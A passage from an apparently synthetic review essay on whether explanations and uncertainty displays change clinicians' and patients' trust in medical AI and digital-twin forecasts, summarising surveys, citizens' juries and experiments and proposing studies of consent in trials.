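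Of the models in these studies, a Danish one for an online mental health clinic comes closest to giving a distribution. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists who were trying it on invented patients. The model estimates the probability that each of four treatments is the right one and displays its uncertainty as violin plots, which are wider at more likely values. The psychologists found the plots helpful because they expected some cases to be ambiguous. They would trust the model for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview.

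The violin plots that Kelly and colleagues studied show the uncertainty in a classifier's answer. The spread in a digital twin's predictions mostly shows how differently the same patient's year could turn out, so a clinician who took a wide spread as a sign of a bad model would be misreading it. The study also examined how trust forms, not whether the plots improved decisions.

Jackson and colleagues found two studies on showing clinicians how certain an AI is. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI displayed high certainty. A digital twin whose range of predicted outcomes is too narrow could have the same effect, and a feature attribution for its mean prediction would not reveal the problem.

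To test this, researchers could use past patients whose outcomes they already have. Clinicians would state the chance that a patient's ADAS-Cog score will exceed 31, then see the twin and state it again. For some patients, the researchers would deliberately narrow the spread. Suppose the true chance is 25% and the narrowed twin puts it at 2.3%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happens (1 if the score exceeds 31, otherwise 0), rewards clinicians who resist the error:

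| Clinician's final estimate | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 2.3% (accepts the faulty twin) | 0.239 |
| 15% (partly resists) | 0.198 |
| 25% (the true chance) | 0.188 |

Another group should see deliberately wrong explanations, to test whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this kind of control in ten cases. It shuffled the pairs of features and contributions, had experts check that the results weren't accidentally plausible, and didn't tell the clinicians.

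The same experiment could compare intrinsic and post-hoc explanations more fairly than the COVID-19 study did. Two different models usually make different forecasts, so a difference in clinicians' decisions might come from the forecasts rather than the explanations. The precision network in Unlearn's published neural Boltzmann machine is a single linear layer, so one group of clinicians could see its largest coefficients, another could see SHAP values for the spread of the same twin, and a third could see the twin alone. All three groups would see identical forecasts.

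## Do explanations change patients' trust?

Patients seldom see a model's output or get the chance to overrule it. They can agree to the model's use, follow the resulting advice, or seek care elsewhere. Most of the evidence on what they want comes from members of the public who imagined being patients, and nearly all of it concerns diagnosis rather than forecasts.

### When explanation costs accuracy

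*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, roughly representative of England, who spent five days questioning experts and debating. They chose between three hypothetical automated systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as the expert, and people could find out which variables mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

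| Votes (of 36) | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Thirteen jurors thought it at least fairly important for a transplant patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted to give up any accuracy for one. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody cares what order the balls came out in. But job applicants and offenders could use an explanation to do better next time. A patient who is predicted to decline may be more like the job applicant, since she too wants to know what she could change. Van der Veer and colleagues list prognosis among the decisions that still need study.

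The witnesses in the medical scenarios may have led the jurors to favour accuracy. They included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, while the witnesses for the other two scenarios were people who would operate the systems.

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose 12 times between imaginary AI systems that differed in six features. They used the choices to estimate the utility of each feature's levels, then calculated each feature's share of the total weight. A physician's final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%.

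These weights depend on the levels on offer. None of the Danish systems performed worse than a doctor, as Ploug and colleagues point out, so respondents never had to consider a bad one. An American survey shows how much this matters. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between hypothetical visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI as good as one raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, and AI better than a specialist raised it by 32.5. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points. Performance therefore came first. But without the worst level, the range for performance shrinks to 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, and the clinician comes first. (The visits didn't differ in explanation,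 so this survey can't rank it.)

The type of explanation matters too. The Danish utilities make it possible to compare systems like the jurors' B and C. A system that is significantly better than a doctor but has no explanation scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. One that is only as good as a doctor, but whose decisions are as explainable as a doctor's, scores −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787. If the utilities are on the usual logit scale and everything else is equal, the share of people who would choose the explained system is

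$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.787 + 0.569)}} \approx 0.80.$$

System B's explanation was only partial, however. The closest Danish level is "not as explainable as physician's decision", which lowers the score to −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589, almost the same as the unexplained system's. This calculation is rough because it assigns everyone the average utilities, but it suggests that people would give up accuracy for the kind of explanation they expect from a doctor, and much less accuracy for a list of important variables, which is all a typical SHAP chart provides.

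A tie is still very different from a vote of 31 to 5. The jurors heard five days of evidence and considered a specific emergency, while the Danes read a one-paragraph introduction and considered a generic hospital. Either difference could explain the remaining gap.

Other surveys also disagree. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a similar survey in dermatology, where explainability had a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%, and 41.6% of the patients said they wouldn't rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace its decisions. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then set a slider between accuracy and explainability. They valued explainability but gave accuracy priority. All these choices were hypothetical and based on an assumed trade-off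 between the two, which a particular model may not have.

### Feeling that one understands

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, studied what happens when people get an explanation. They ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and a sixth with online advertisements. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants in the first experiment rated how well they understood how a dermatologist or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, wrote down how they thought it was done, and then rated their understanding again.

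In a poster on an earlier version of the work, Cadario (2020) reports that people's ratings of how well they understood the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale after they tried to explain what doctors do. Their ratings for the algorithm hardly moved, from 3.99 to 3.83. The participants knew little about either process, but only the algorithm seemed opaque to them. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) note in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that it extends to things as ordinary as zippers.

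In two further experiments, some participants saw a single diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm assesses a mole. The diagram raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the algorithm by 1.4 to 1.5 points, and their stated intention to use it by 0.7 to 0.8. Intention to use a doctor did not fall, and the gap between the two intentions closed in one experiment and shrank from 1.08 points to 0.58 in the other.

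The advertisements tested behaviour, though only whether people clicked. Google displayed two versions of an advertisement for a real skin cancer app 14,013 times in total. The version that mentioned that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles had a click-through rate of 6.36%, against 3.29% for the version without those words. This is a large effect for a small change in wording, but it is weaker evidence about trust, because clicking requires no commitment and Google's system may have shown the two versions to different kinds of people.

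So a short explanation can make people more willing to use medical AI, but it may not indicate how accurate the AI is. One of the diagrams showed that the algorithm compares a mole with libraries of benign and cancerous ones, which would also be true of an app that missed half of all melanomas.

### Predicting what the model will do

Cadario and colleagues' ratings measure only how well people feel they understand the model. A stricter test of understanding is whether they can predict its output for new cases, including those it will get wrong.

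The Alzheimer's patient whose twin has a mean of 25 in 12 months might well move from 4 to 6 on the seven-point trust scale if her doctor told her that the model learned from thousands of earlier patients and that her current score matters most. She could then be tested with ten two-choice questions, such as whether a patient who scores 24 today would worsen by more or less than five points, or whether a missing spinal fluid test would widen the range or leave it unchanged. She would probably get about five right, the average for guessing, because the doctor's explanation doesn't answer either question. A plot of the forecast against the current score would answer the first, although she might find it less satisfying.

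*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with and without AI. Some of them saw explanations written by a language model. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI. They trusted the written explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. According to MIT's account, incorrect advice did not sway the clinicians, while Columbia's more cautious account is that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't vanish.

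This is a bad sign for any plan to give patients narratives like the one GPT-4o wrote for GITO's blood pressure forecasts. Part of the appeal of a vague explanation may be that it contains little a lay reader could check and find false.

People may also make little use of information that *would* help them predict errors. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, some of the imaginary AI systems were described as trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients. A Black woman with a rash could reasonably expect more mistakes from such a system. Yet respondents as a whole were no less likely to choose it than a system whose training data was not described. They may have assumed that the undescribed data was similarly skewed, or they may not have realized that skewed data could lead to more errors for some patients.

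### Does trust follow the doctor?

Perhaps patients don't need to understand the model because they trust the person using it. Interviews in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* support this idea. Participants did not think it essential to understand how AI works, and a professional's endorsement was often enough. "I have no basis to question it, and I must trust this," one man said. But he also said he trusted doctors and scans because somebody had explained them in a way that seemed logical to him, so he did want an explanation from a person.

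Survey results are similar. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* covers 123 patients at a German hospital. Their median confidence was 2 for recommendations from a language model alone and 5 for those from a doctor, whether or not the doctor also used a language model. Bracic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which respondents were substantially more likely to choose AI if a primary care clinician nudged them towards it, and demonstrated accuracy had a similar effect.

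In two German experiments, Schaffernak (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people, and then another 570, to imagine four eye consultations. The physician always made the final diagnosis. In some versions, AI only highlighted features in the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis, and the provider's perceived trustworthiness averaged 5.40 and 4.93. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly (5.62 and 5.42).

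The second experiment also varied when the physician looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only if the physician saw it together with the images, not if she had formed her own opinion first. She used the AI and signed off on the result each time, so her endorsement alone can't easily explain these differences. People seem to want a doctor who could have disagreed with the AI. The consultations took place in unfamiliar settings, such as a new clinic, so a doctor whom the patient has known for years might lose less trust.

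Patients can also use AI to check their physician, which can affect how much they trust the physician. Most participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* said that consulting AI had maintained or strengthened that trust, often because the AI and the physician agreed.

The claim that trust follows the doctor is therefore about half right. None of these studies varied the doctor's endorsement and the explanation separately, so they can't show whether an explanation adds anything once a trusted doctor has recommended the model. Comparing results across studies doesn't help much either. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition.

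### People whose twins are used in trials

Nobody seems to have published a study of how trial participants feel about having a digital twin, or of whether an explanation changes their willingness to take part. The same goes for people whose records train models that produce synthetic data. There also appears to be no published survey of the information consent forms give either group.

Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute over whether informed consent requires some understanding of how the system reaches its output or an understanding of the likely benefits and harms. What the forms *should* say depends on which view is right. The second seems to fit better when a randomised trial uses the twin only to adjust the final analysis. A participant in such a trial needs to know that the forecast won't affect her care, whether it lowers her chance of being given placebo, and who will see it.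 An explanation of energy functions would not tell her any of this. She may also not want to learn that a model predicts she will lose five points in a year.

People whose records train a model have other concerns, such as who may buy the model or its synthetic records. They also need to know what withdrawing their records does, because deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

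Researchers could do the cheapest missing study without recruiting participants. They would collect consent forms from trials that use digital twins and from the registries that supply training data, then count how many forms mention simulation, commercial use, patients' access to their own forecasts, and withdrawal after training.

The other missing study is a randomised comparison of consent procedures within real trials. Half the people invited would read a standard form, and the other half would also get a one-page explanation of the twin and a record of its past errors. Independently of this, the study doctor would either recommend the use of twins or describe it neutrally. The researchers would record who enrols, how well people think they understand the twin, and how they score on a prediction quiz like the one above. Detecting a rise in enrolment from 70% to 80% would require about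 580 people, more than most ALS trials recruit, so several trials would have to cooperate.

The test of misplaced trust would need invented patients, because it would be wrong to give participants a false forecast of their own decline. Participants would see several digital twins, some of them inaccurate, along with each twin's past errors, and say which ones they would allow in their own trial. If the one-page explanation made them accept the inaccurate twins as readily as the accurate ones, it would have raised their trust without helping them judge the model.
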